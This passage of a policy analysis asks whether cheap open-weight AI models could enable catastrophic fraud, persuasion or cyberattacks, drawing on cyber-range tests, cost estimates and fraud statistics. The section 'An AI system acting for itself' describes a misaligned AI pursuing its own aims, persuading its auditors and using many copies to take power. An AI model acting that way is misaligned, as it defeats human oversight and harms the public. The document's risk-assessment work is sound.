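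Researchers disagree about how soon the gains run out. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (2026), Joel Becker recalls that he and his colleagues expected models to level off quickly on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks, but when they collected more data, performance kept rising. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found that gains did plateau for the models released in every half-year he examined. Much of the difference may be because his data come largely from questions with short answers, where a model has less chance to test its work.

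Tasks that depend on judgement are harder still. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, asked models to design new AI tests for its November 2026 update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

### Whether open-weight models gain as much

On short tasks, the best open-weight models seem to gain about as much from extra tokens as closed models of similar ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier, at both 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per task.

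On long tasks, open models have levelled off sooner. In a simulated network attack with 32 steps, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average with 100 million tokens, while the best American models reached 28.5. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going. More tokens might help a model keep a plan going, but they probably wouldn't do much to make up for a lack of skill.

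Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took nine times as much computing to train and scored higher at every token budget. On a test of scientific programming, it also gained five times as much from each extra token. The smaller model gained as much or more only on easier tests. Extra inference was therefore a poor substitute for extra training when the tasks were harder, which is where an attacker would most want it to work.

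He estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing needs about 25 times more inference to reach the same score. (His example token counts, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of only 14.) With a factor of 25 for each tenfold gap in training, Ord's weaker model would need about 16,000 times more inference to make up for a thousandfold gap, close to Ord's own figure of 10,000. But it would probably reach its plateau before catching up.

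### Teams of agents

Teams of agents can get further than separate attempts because one agent's partial result can help the others. *WybeCoder* (2026) used a team of agents to write programs and machine-checked proofs that the programs were correct. One team did better than two independent teams splitting the same budget, up to about 1,200 calls to the model. A single agent did better than two independent agents splitting the same budget only up to about 22 calls.

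Elsewhere, teams of agents become less efficient once they grow past a small size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) had agents build web applications and found that tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that, coordination took up a growing share of the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and that agents that worked without communicating did not correct one another's errors. A theoretical paper, *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), attributes the limit partly to failures that the agents share. These results suggest that an attacker could not count on a thousand copies of a modest model to match one brilliant expert.

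### Which effect wins

Which of Ord's effects matters more depends on how many answers an attacker needs and what it costs to check them. METR's *Metrics of model ability* (2026) describes a useful measure, the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. It also recommends counting every expense, including experiments. If each attempt costs c to run and v to check, and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is (c + v) / p.

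If an attempt costs $10, has a 2 per cent chance of success, and can be checked by a computer for almost nothing, a success costs about $500 on average. With 100 times more inference it would cost about $50,000, which a criminal gang could still afford. For a few answers of this kind, Ord's second effect easily outweighs the first, as long as the model has some chance of success. The first effect outweighs the second for a campaign that needs a thousand agents working all month, because 100 times more inference would raise the monthly bill from $4.5 million to $450 million.

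Now suppose, as a made-up example, that each check is a physical experiment that costs $5,000 and takes a week. A success would cost about $250,500 on average, and making the model free would save only $500 of that. If the experiments ran one after another, a success would take nearly a year on average.

Extra computing could still help by improving each idea before anyone tests it. If longer reasoning raised the chance of success from 2 to 10 per cent, the average number of experiments needed would fall from 50 to 10. But the model would have to improve its ideas without seeing any results, and AISI finds that extra computing helps little where feedback is weak or absent. The experimenter's skill matters too, because a badly run experiment can fail even when the model's idea is right.

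## Which harms need many copies, and which need a single success?

Running a thousand copies of a model costs between 16 and 1,000 times as much as running one. Whether the extra copies are worth the money to an attacker depends on how much damage they add.

### Volume, search, spread and control

In fraud and propaganda, harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of copies. Each copy holds its own conversations or writes its own posts, so if one copy can defraud two people a month, a thousand copies can defraud about 2,000. Someone with little computing power can do only a little harm this way.

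An attacker looking for a flaw in a program, or for a design that works, needs to find it only once. If one copy of the model would take T days on average, n copies searching independently would take about T/n days. Extra copies shorten the search but don't make what they find more damaging, so a patient attacker needs only a few.

Speed matters when defenders may fix the flaw first. Suppose one copy needs 1,000 days on average to find a flaw, defenders need 100 days on average to find and repair it, and each side's chance of success is the same every day. One copy then has a 9 per cent chance of finding the flaw before defenders repair it. Ten copies have a 50 per cent chance, and a hundred have a 91 per cent chance.

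Contagious pathogens and self-spreading malware multiply without the model's help, so the number of model copies is a poor guide to the danger from those that spread well. If each infection causes two more, an attacker who starts with 1,024 infections instead of one saves only ten rounds of spread. But if each infection causes an average of half another, one starting infection leads to an average of only two in total, counting itself, so the damage depends on how many infections the attacker starts.

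Lasting control over a society takes the most sustained effort. Whoever holds it has to watch people, punish resistance, keep supplies moving and hold off rivals, in many places at once and for years. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) counts mass surveillance and automated drone swarms among the threats that grow more severe with scale. At Moonshot's prices, Kimi K3.1 Pro could read 1,000 tokens of messages a day from each of 50 million people for about $100,000 a day, which most governments could afford. They would still need access to the messages and enough police to act on what the model found.

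### Puri's simulated campaigns

Puri, a researcher at the American policy research organisation RAND, argues that rules based on large amounts of computing miss the harm that small models can do. He defines small models as those with under 30 billion parameters, about a hundredth the size of K3.1 Pro.

Puri started with test results for more than 5,000 open-weight models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, expert knowledge and following instructions, and tracked how large a model had to be to reach a given average. The size needed to average 35 per cent fell about tenfold in a year, apparently the year to spring 2025. The leaderboard's best model averaged only 52 per cent, so these abilities were modest by today's standards. Puri also warns that developers may have tuned some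 models to the tests, in which case the real fall was smaller.

He then rebuilt four kinds of campaign, using past cases to set their size.

| Campaign | Past case | What Puri simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing (deceptive emails written for particular people) | A 2015 fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti more than $46 million | 2,500–25,000 emails over 15–30 days |
| Propaganda botnet | 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum | 50,000–100,000 posts over 15–30 days |
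| Fake nude images for blackmail | DeepNude, a 2019 program with over 95,000 downloads in its first week | 75,000–150,000 images over 50–100 days |
| Voice-cloning fraud | Phone scams of the early 2020s | One spoken reply within 1–2 seconds |

Puri estimated the computing each campaign needed by measuring how much computation a V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, used to produce each piece of text, image or audio. He repeated the estimate for each campaign many times with different message lengths, model sizes and timescales. He multiplied the top of each range by ten to allow for work he had left out, such as research on the victims. Ten V100s, which he says cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, provided more computing than the upper bound for every campaign.

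The result is easy to believe. A hundred thousand posts of 100 tokens each come to 10 million tokens. K3.1 Pro could generate that many in about 80 minutes, for under $70, on the B300 server that Spheron rented out.

But getting 13,000 accounts and keeping Twitter from closing them would have been much harder than writing the Brexit tweets. Each account posted about five tweets over two weeks, and a few dozen people could have typed them all by hand. Puri's simulation takes the accounts as given, and his spear-phishing simulation likewise assumes that the attacker already controls email accounts inside the company. The study therefore gives good evidence that the need for computing power does not stop campaigns like these, but it gives almost no evidence about how many people could carry one out.

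It also assumes that small models do the work well enough, which Puri admits nobody has fully proved. The assumption looks reasonable for short messages and simple fakes. In one experiment he cites, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were about as politically persuasive as many larger ones. In another, people spotted fake faces only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It is harder for a model to sustain a long fraud in which the victim asks awkward questions.

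All four campaigns are harmful, but none comes near a catastrophe. Ubiquiti lost less than a twentieth of California's $1 billion threshold. Puri answers the argument from scale by saying that a modest campaign can have a large effect, and suggests that the Brexit botnet may have influenced a major political event, though we can't tell from the number of posts whether it did.

Puri also compares the campaigns with five ordinary uses of AI: recognising objects for a self-driving car, predicting protein structures, transcribing calls, screening email for phishing and training a system that recommends products. He concludes that each of these uses needs more computing than any of the campaigns. If so, a limit on computing strict enough to stop the campaigns would also stop much legitimate work.

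His own figures do not fully support the comparison. He puts a day of transcription for a 20-seat call centre at 10 to 100 trillion operations, and a day of email screening for 1,000 staff at 100 to 1,000 trillion. Even the smallest version of his botnet needs about 10,000 trillion, because it generates 50,000 posts of 50 tokens each with a 2-billion-parameter model, and a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token. A weaker form of the policy argument still holds. Predicting 559 protein structures takes 100,000 trillion to 1 million trillion operations, and training the recommendation system takes more, so a limit low enough to block the small botnet would also block both.

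### Can fraud add up to a catastrophe?

Computing is so cheap that an attacker could try to cause a catastrophe just by running many copies of a model. Fraud is the best test of whether this would work, because victims and banks report their losses in money.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts about a million complaints of internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. AI was involved in 22,364 of the complaints (2 per cent), which accounted for $893 million of the losses (4 per cent). The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average. Criminals may use AI more in kinds of fraud that cause larger losses, so the difference doesn't show that AI doubles what a victim loses.

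Many victims can't tell whether a model wrote to them, and the FBI acknowledges that its AI figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Many victims also never report the crime. The Consumer Federation of America tries to correct for unreported crimes and puts American losses at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's. The federation seems to have scaled up the FBI's AI figure by about the same factor as total losses, so its estimate adds little evidence about AI's share.

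The $6.3 billion in losses is well above California's threshold, but it comes from a very large number of separate frauds, and the law requires the damage to come from a single incident. Bostrom's economic threshold, a fall of more than half in world output, is much higher. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an industry-backed group that INTERPOL cites, estimates worldwide losses from organised fraud at $442 billion a year, or less than half of 1 per cent of world output. INTERPOL (2026) also reports that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods. Even if every scam took 4.5 times as much money, the total would be about $2 trillion, or less than 2 per cent of output, and most of that would be money changing hands rather than lost production.

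Losses also don't rise in proportion to attempts when someone is checking the payments. In Britain, cases of unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal spends a customer's money without permission, rose 11 per cent in 2025 to 3.81 million. Losses fell 5 per cent to £703 million, according to the banking trade body UK Finance (2026), so the average loss per case fell by about 14 per cent. Banks and card companies stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take this way, according to Payment Expert (2026).

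Banks do less well when criminals persuade customers to send the money themselves. Losses from those scams rose 19 per cent to £576 million while cases rose only 7 per cent, and losses from investment scams rose 40 per cent. UK Finance does not count AI-assisted scams separately, but a persuasive model should help criminals most with this kind of fraud. Two-thirds of the cases began online, so banks often get involved only at the end.

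Organised fraud also needs people to handle the money. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people from inside romance-baiting operations, which build a relationship with a victim over weeks and then push a fake investment. In one Myanmar division of about 300 staff, 87 per cent found victims and chatted with them. The other 13 per cent ran the operation, took the victims' money, laundered it and maintained the technology.

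Models could probably take over much of the chatting in romance-baiting scams. In a small trial, Gressel and colleagues had 22 people exchange messages for a week with two partners, a human and a model posing as a human. When the partner asked them to do something, 46 per cent complied with the model and 18 per cent with the human. Three widely used safety filters also failed to flag any of the romance-baiting conversations, because friendly messages look harmless.

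If models did all the chatting, the division could do the same business with about 40 people. To cheat ten times as many victims, it would also have to move ten times as much money, which is harder to automate and easier for banks to notice. INTERPOL finds that fraud networks increasingly work with specialist laundering groups. It also warns that AI agents can now plan and carry out whole fraud campaigns. Fraud networks may therefore stop needing human staff, but they will still need bank accounts and victims with savings.

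### Can persuasion?

Models are already very good at changing minds in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,978 conversations in which models or people tried to change someone's views on British policy or, in the last experiment, to get them to donate to charity. The models beat ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the models' average.

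The models' advantage seems to come from the quantity of argument they produce. They wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it.

Much of the persuasive effect fades within months. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A propagandist who wants a lasting change would therefore have to keep getting people's attention.

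A typical conversation in these experiments had six exchanges, and a million conversations of that length would cost less than $50,000 at Moonshot's prices. Getting a million people to spend 14 minutes each arguing about policy with a stranger would be far harder. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the signing of real petitions by more than 10 points, but cautions that such long exchanges may be hard to scale outside a paid survey.

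For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for their own purposes. For eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the conversation allowed. Another group used an ordinary version and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

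The quiet campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On whether to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the quiet campaign shifted opinion by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. Some of this gap is due to timing, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade. But even among people who had given the chatbot a chance to persuade them in the day before the final survey, the quiet campaign's effect was less than a third of the open conversation's.

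A large part of the problem was that the message seldom reached users. The chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the message. Velez and colleagues had chosen a subject that comes up easily, and partway through they added features to steer users towards economic topics. Users who seemed likely to give the chatbot more chances to raise basic income heard its arguments more often, but their views shifted no more than other users' did. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

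Someone who downloads a model, unlike a company that runs a popular chatbot, has no users and must find an audience through other people's platforms. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how, in October 2026, OpenAI stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to place almost 100 invented news stories in small and medium-sized outlets, under the names of seven fictitious reporters. Some outlets published them. With an open-weight model, the operatives could have avoided OpenAI's monitoring, but they would still have had to get past editors, and each published story would have reached only that outlet's readers.

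Money can buy an audience. Researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project counted 220 AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 American midterm campaign, worth more than $137 million, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026). The total value in the 2024 cycle was $50,000. The increase shows that campaigns have adopted the technology, but it does not show whether the advertisements worked. They averaged over $600,000 each, so most of the money presumably went on showing them to voters, and a cheaper model does not reduce that cost.

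Platform defences are a less reliable limit. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer quoted by Xinhua, points out that a propagandist can keep producing slight variations of a post until some get past the moderators. More copies of a model would help produce those variations. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites officials who say that cooperation between the American government, the states and technology companies has also weakened.

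A small effect can still have a large consequence in a close election, as Velez and colleagues say of their own result. Changing who governs a country could matter enormously, but propaganda would be one cause among many, and the catastrophe would depend on what the winners did. Felix Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, doubts that AI will significantly shape election results soon and worries more about a slow loss of trust in institutions.

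*Risks from AI persuasion* describes a much worse outcome, in which highly persuasive AI might stop ideologies from losing followers and changing as people pass them on. Groups would then shield their members from every rival's AI, and in the extreme case the result could be completely isolated camps or a stable authoritarian state. The experiments found nothing close to this, though none lasted long enough to rule it out. Besides a large volume of persuasion, it would require somebody to control which AI systems people could use for decades.

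### An AI system acting for itself

An AI system might also pursue its own aims against the wishes of the people who run it. How many copies it would need depends mostly on whether it had to take and hold power and on how much of the work people would do for it.

The argument that an AI system would need many copies to hold power rests on how much labour control requires. INTERPOL says that even scam centres, which only have to deceive people, involve hundreds of thousands of workers. A system that meant to hold power without human cooperation would have to do the work of officials, engineers and police while people tried to stop it. At the rates for K3.1 Pro, a million agents on long tasks would need about 800,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which would rent for $4 billion to $5 billion a month. Very few organisations have that much computing power. Ord points out that the same chips would run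 fewer copies if the system needed long reasoning to perform well.

Destruction would take much less. A system that did not depend on anything still working afterwards could do enough damage with one success, if the harm then spread by itself. It would still need whatever else a human attacker needs, such as materials and laboratory work.

People might also do much of the work. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with the wrong aims could use persuasion to sway important decisions, including those made by its auditors. Limited attention constrains mass propaganda, but it would offer little protection here because an auditor's job is to read what the system writes. The system might achieve more through a few conversations with the right people than through a million conversations with voters.

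The copies may also exist already. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, and the companies that run the chatbots pay for the computing. If all the copies of a popular model shared a harmful aim, the model would not need to get more copies running. But the copies would still have to work together, and most of them handle short, separate tasks for different customers. Copies of an open-weight model are even more scattered, running on hardware that belongs to many unrelated owners, any of whom can switch off their own copies.

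The argument that a system needs many copies is therefore strong if it tries to rule alone, but weak if it only tries to destroy or has a government or large company working for it.

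## How far does a cheap model carry a cyberattack?

A cyberattack needs no laboratory or rare materials, so it is the hardest test of the argument that capable actors will remain few. A damaging attack usually has four stages. The attackers find a flaw in some software, use it or a stolen password to break into a network, keep their access until they reach something valuable, and do damage that the victim cannot quickly repair. There is strong evidence that models can find flaws and break in, but little evidence that they can keep access or cause lasting damage.

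### Finding a flaw

Someone looking for a new software flaw needs a copy of the software, computing power, and a way to check each suspected flaw. Much software is free to download, and a real flaw makes the program malfunction, so repeated attempts work well.

The best closed models now find unknown flaws in real products. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that on a test using real software and hardware, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14 and 17 per cent at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, "Elite".

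OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra on a web browser with up to 64 subagents, which are copies that each take on part of a task. The model found several previously unknown flaws, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Human experts checked the findings but were not allowed to suggest ideas. At Moonshot's prices, running 64 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro on long tasks would cost about $9,500 a day, so a gang with $1 million could run that many for more than three months.

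The gang's team would be less skilled, though. When UK AISI and CAISI asked Kimi K3 to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, it scored 32 per cent. It never took over the program, the most serious result, which the best closed models of the time managed in about half of the cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on the same test. Different testers ran the two models, which may explain part of the gap, but probably not much.

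Most attackers don't need a new security flaw. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that researchers and companies had recorded over 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI and finds that attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, about the same share as before. Because the total more than doubled, the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, to about 1,400. Attackers left the other 98,600 or so unused, so a shortage of flaws does not limit most of them.

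### Breaking into a network

AISI tests break-ins on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One is The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on which GLM-5.2 stalled. It involves about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs machinery. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on both ranges, and found that the models kept doing better as they used more tokens, without levelling off.

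In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. By May, a newer version of it had completed both ranges, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has much stronger security and no route left open on purpose. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had completed it.

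| Simulated network | Model | Weights | Successful attempts | Tokens and cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 6 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Closed | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | Open | 1 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
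| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 12 of 12 | 73 million tokens, $168 (medians) |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Closed | All completed attempts | $429 (median) |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | None | |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the count of 12 attempts, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the Zero Energy costs. The success rates are rough because there were so few attempts. Kimi K3's one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 45 per cent.

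AISI switched off the closed models' safeguards for these tests, so a customer using the public versions would not get the same results. Zorz lists other reasons for caution. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but nobody responding to alarms. AISI had turned off one important Windows security feature for technical reasons, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The models also needed to obtain only one administrator's credentials, which is well short of doing damage.

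However, some of the differences from real life make the test harder. Zero Energy had no careless users and none of the old, forgotten systems that most large organisations have, and no human expert steered the models. Models have also already broken into real systems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did so during security tests over the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means.

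### Open-weight models on the same tests

In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. A 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, compared with $46 with the open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag of another open model, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

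A newer open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges with better security than The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, about five months after Mythos 5. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the cost was about $42 per successful run and that K3.1 Pro refused nothing.

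Moonshot had tried to prevent this. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company reduced the amount of hacking data before it released the weights. The model might have been more dangerous without the cut, but it still matched what had been among the best closed models five months earlier. A lot of hacking skill is general programming skill, which Moonshot's customers want.

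If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model will be able to solve Zero Energy in the first half of 2027. At $42 a run, $1 million would pay for almost 24,000 successful attacks on networks like the ones K3.1 Pro has already beaten. Computing is therefore not what limits break-ins at small and medium-sized companies.

### Holding access

Some attackers need only minutes inside a network, but those who want to steal secrets or prepare sabotage may have to stay for weeks. They must avoid notice, work from machines that investigators cannot trace to them, and keep going when the victim changes something. A model can do the routine work cheaply. One copy of K3.1 Pro working an hour a day would cost about $190 a month per network.

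Whether a model can stay hidden is much less certain, because AISI's ranges had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Even a small risk of detection at each step adds up. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had an independent 5 per cent chance of alerting someone who would then throw the attacker out, only 19 per cent of otherwise successful attacks would finish, compared with 72 per cent if the chance were 1 per cent.

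Speed partly makes up for being easy to detect. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was 15.4 hours, so a company whose security staff went home at 6 pm could lose its network by 9:30 the next morning. A large bank with staff watching around the clock is a harder target than a town council. Attackers therefore still have plenty of potential victims, but not necessarily the ones whose failure would be catastrophic.

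### The attacks of autumn 2026

Until September, the worst fears about AI and hacking had not come true. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Software companies then released fixes at record rates, but Martin found no comparable rise in attacks.

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said AI-driven attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were pairing software meant for authorised security testing with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The resold access let them avoid paying full price or opening their own accounts. The NCSC said these tools were faster, more thorough and cheaper than human attackers. But it had seen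 no new kinds of weakness, and it said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The tools were also noisy and easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future ones may not be.

The FBI also warned on 5 December of campaigns that had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the American cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" such attacks on public bodies and infrastructure organisations. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). Neither the FBI nor the NCSC has published a count of incidents, so the size of the rise is unclear.

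The most popular of the tools spread quickly. Its makers released it in July as free software for security testers, and criminals were using it by August. After 8 October it was no longer on the code-sharing site GitHub. ThreatRoundup cites a search of the internet that found 8,427 control panels for the tool between June and late November, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the tool left GitHub. Some belonged to researchers, and the search would have missed any hidden ones. Even so, thousands of people or groups seem to have the means to run automated attacks.

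The most alarming near miss also came in October. PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October its developers issued urgent patches for two critical flaws (*PHP rushes out emergency patches*, The Next Web, 2026), which security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others limited access to their sites while they made repairs. By 26 October, SC Media UK was reporting successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

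That month, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert described "Black October" as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) nevertheless reads reports of overworked emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, because people were rushing to repair the internet. The PHP case partly supports him. Defenders found the flaws first and had a repair ready within days of the leak, but if a criminal had found them first, there would have been no repair to install.

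### NotPetya and Stuxnet

Two attacks that predate capable AI models show what it takes to do serious damage. In June 2017, Russia's military intelligence service released NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine that spread around the world within hours. It disabled computers at the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and many other firms. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion, and by most accounts NotPetya is the most expensive cyberattack on record.

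The Russian team had secret access to a Ukrainian software company from at least April of that year. It also used a hacking tool that American intelligence had developed and others had leaked online. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the tool exploited in March, more than three months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it on all their computers.

Stuxnet did far less financial damage but broke physical machines. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have made it, though neither has admitted this. It destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz, roughly a tenth of the total, before researchers discovered it in 2010. Iran soon replaced them. Preparing the attack took years and required detailed intelligence about the plant. *The New York Times* reported that Israel tested the malware on centrifuges like Iran's, and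 Dutch journalists later reported that an agent recruited by Dutch intelligence helped get the malware into the plant.

A model could now replace much of what Russia used for NotPetya. Writing the malware no longer takes a team of specialists. A leading closed model can find software flaws itself instead of relying on a leaked tool, and open-weight models may be able to do so within a year. It is harder to judge whether a model could break into a software supplier, but a small supplier may be no better defended than the networks K3.1 Pro broke into in AISI's tests.

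Russia had two other advantages that a model doesn't provide. Its officers were safe from arrest at home, and their government was willing to cause enormous damage for no profit. Most criminals want money, and a victim whose files are permanently lost has no reason to pay a ransom. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed and scale but not to change their goals fundamentally. The danger is that the few people who do want destruction will no longer need a state's support.

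A model replaces much less of what went into Stuxnet. It can help with the code and with reading technical manuals, but someone must still find out exactly which machines a plant has and how its operators have set them up. Mistakes at a real plant may alert the owner, and testing the attack in advance requires similar equipment. Claude Mythos Preview's three successes on Cooling Tower show that models can attack a simulated control system, but they are weak evidence that a model could do the same to a working plant, which has engineers, mechanical safety devices and spare parts.

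### Can defenders outspend attackers?

People often reply that defenders can run far more AI than attackers. Large software companies have more money, and they can use better models several months before open-weight versions catch up. They also have the source code and full documentation for their own programs. One fix can protect every user, while an attacker has to break into each victim separately.

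The reply is largely right about finding flaws. If defenders and attackers use equally good models and defenders have a hundred times the computing power, defenders will find a given flaw first about 99 per cent of the time. But finding a flaw doesn't repair it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. VulnCheck reviewed the ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to a November report in *Infosecurity Magazine*. Only about 4 per cent of the total had a confirmed repair. Some of the reports were probably recent and some repairs may be missing from the ledger, but record-keeping can't explain a backlog that large.

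In the earlier race, an attacker needed 1,000 days on average to find a flaw and defenders needed 100 to find and repair it. If defenders with a hundred times the attacker's computing find the flaw in 10 days on average, then need another 90 to write the repair and get everyone to install it, the attacker has a 9.5 per cent chance of finding the flaw while it is still useful. If defenders increase their computing another tenfold and find the flaw in a day on average, that chance falls only to 8.7 per cent. With the original hundredfold advantage, cutting the 90 days to 9 lowers it to 1.9 per cent.

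The example makes defenders' position look better than it is, because attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. NotPetya spread through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched.

Defending a live network is even harder to automate. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues, as Martin reports, that an attacker's software gets a clear signal when it succeeds, while a defender's often does not. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, but a bad repair can shut down the system it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to approve each risky step, so defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". This applies strongly to hospitals, water companies and local councils, but less to software companies, which can test a repair on their own machines before they release it.

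Those organisations can afford to run test attacks, but they lack the staff to fix what the tests find and permission to interrupt services during the repairs. At GPT-6.2 Astra's cost on Zero Energy, a monthly test attack on a similar network would cost about $2,000 a year. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and forecasts AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

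### How far from a catastrophe?

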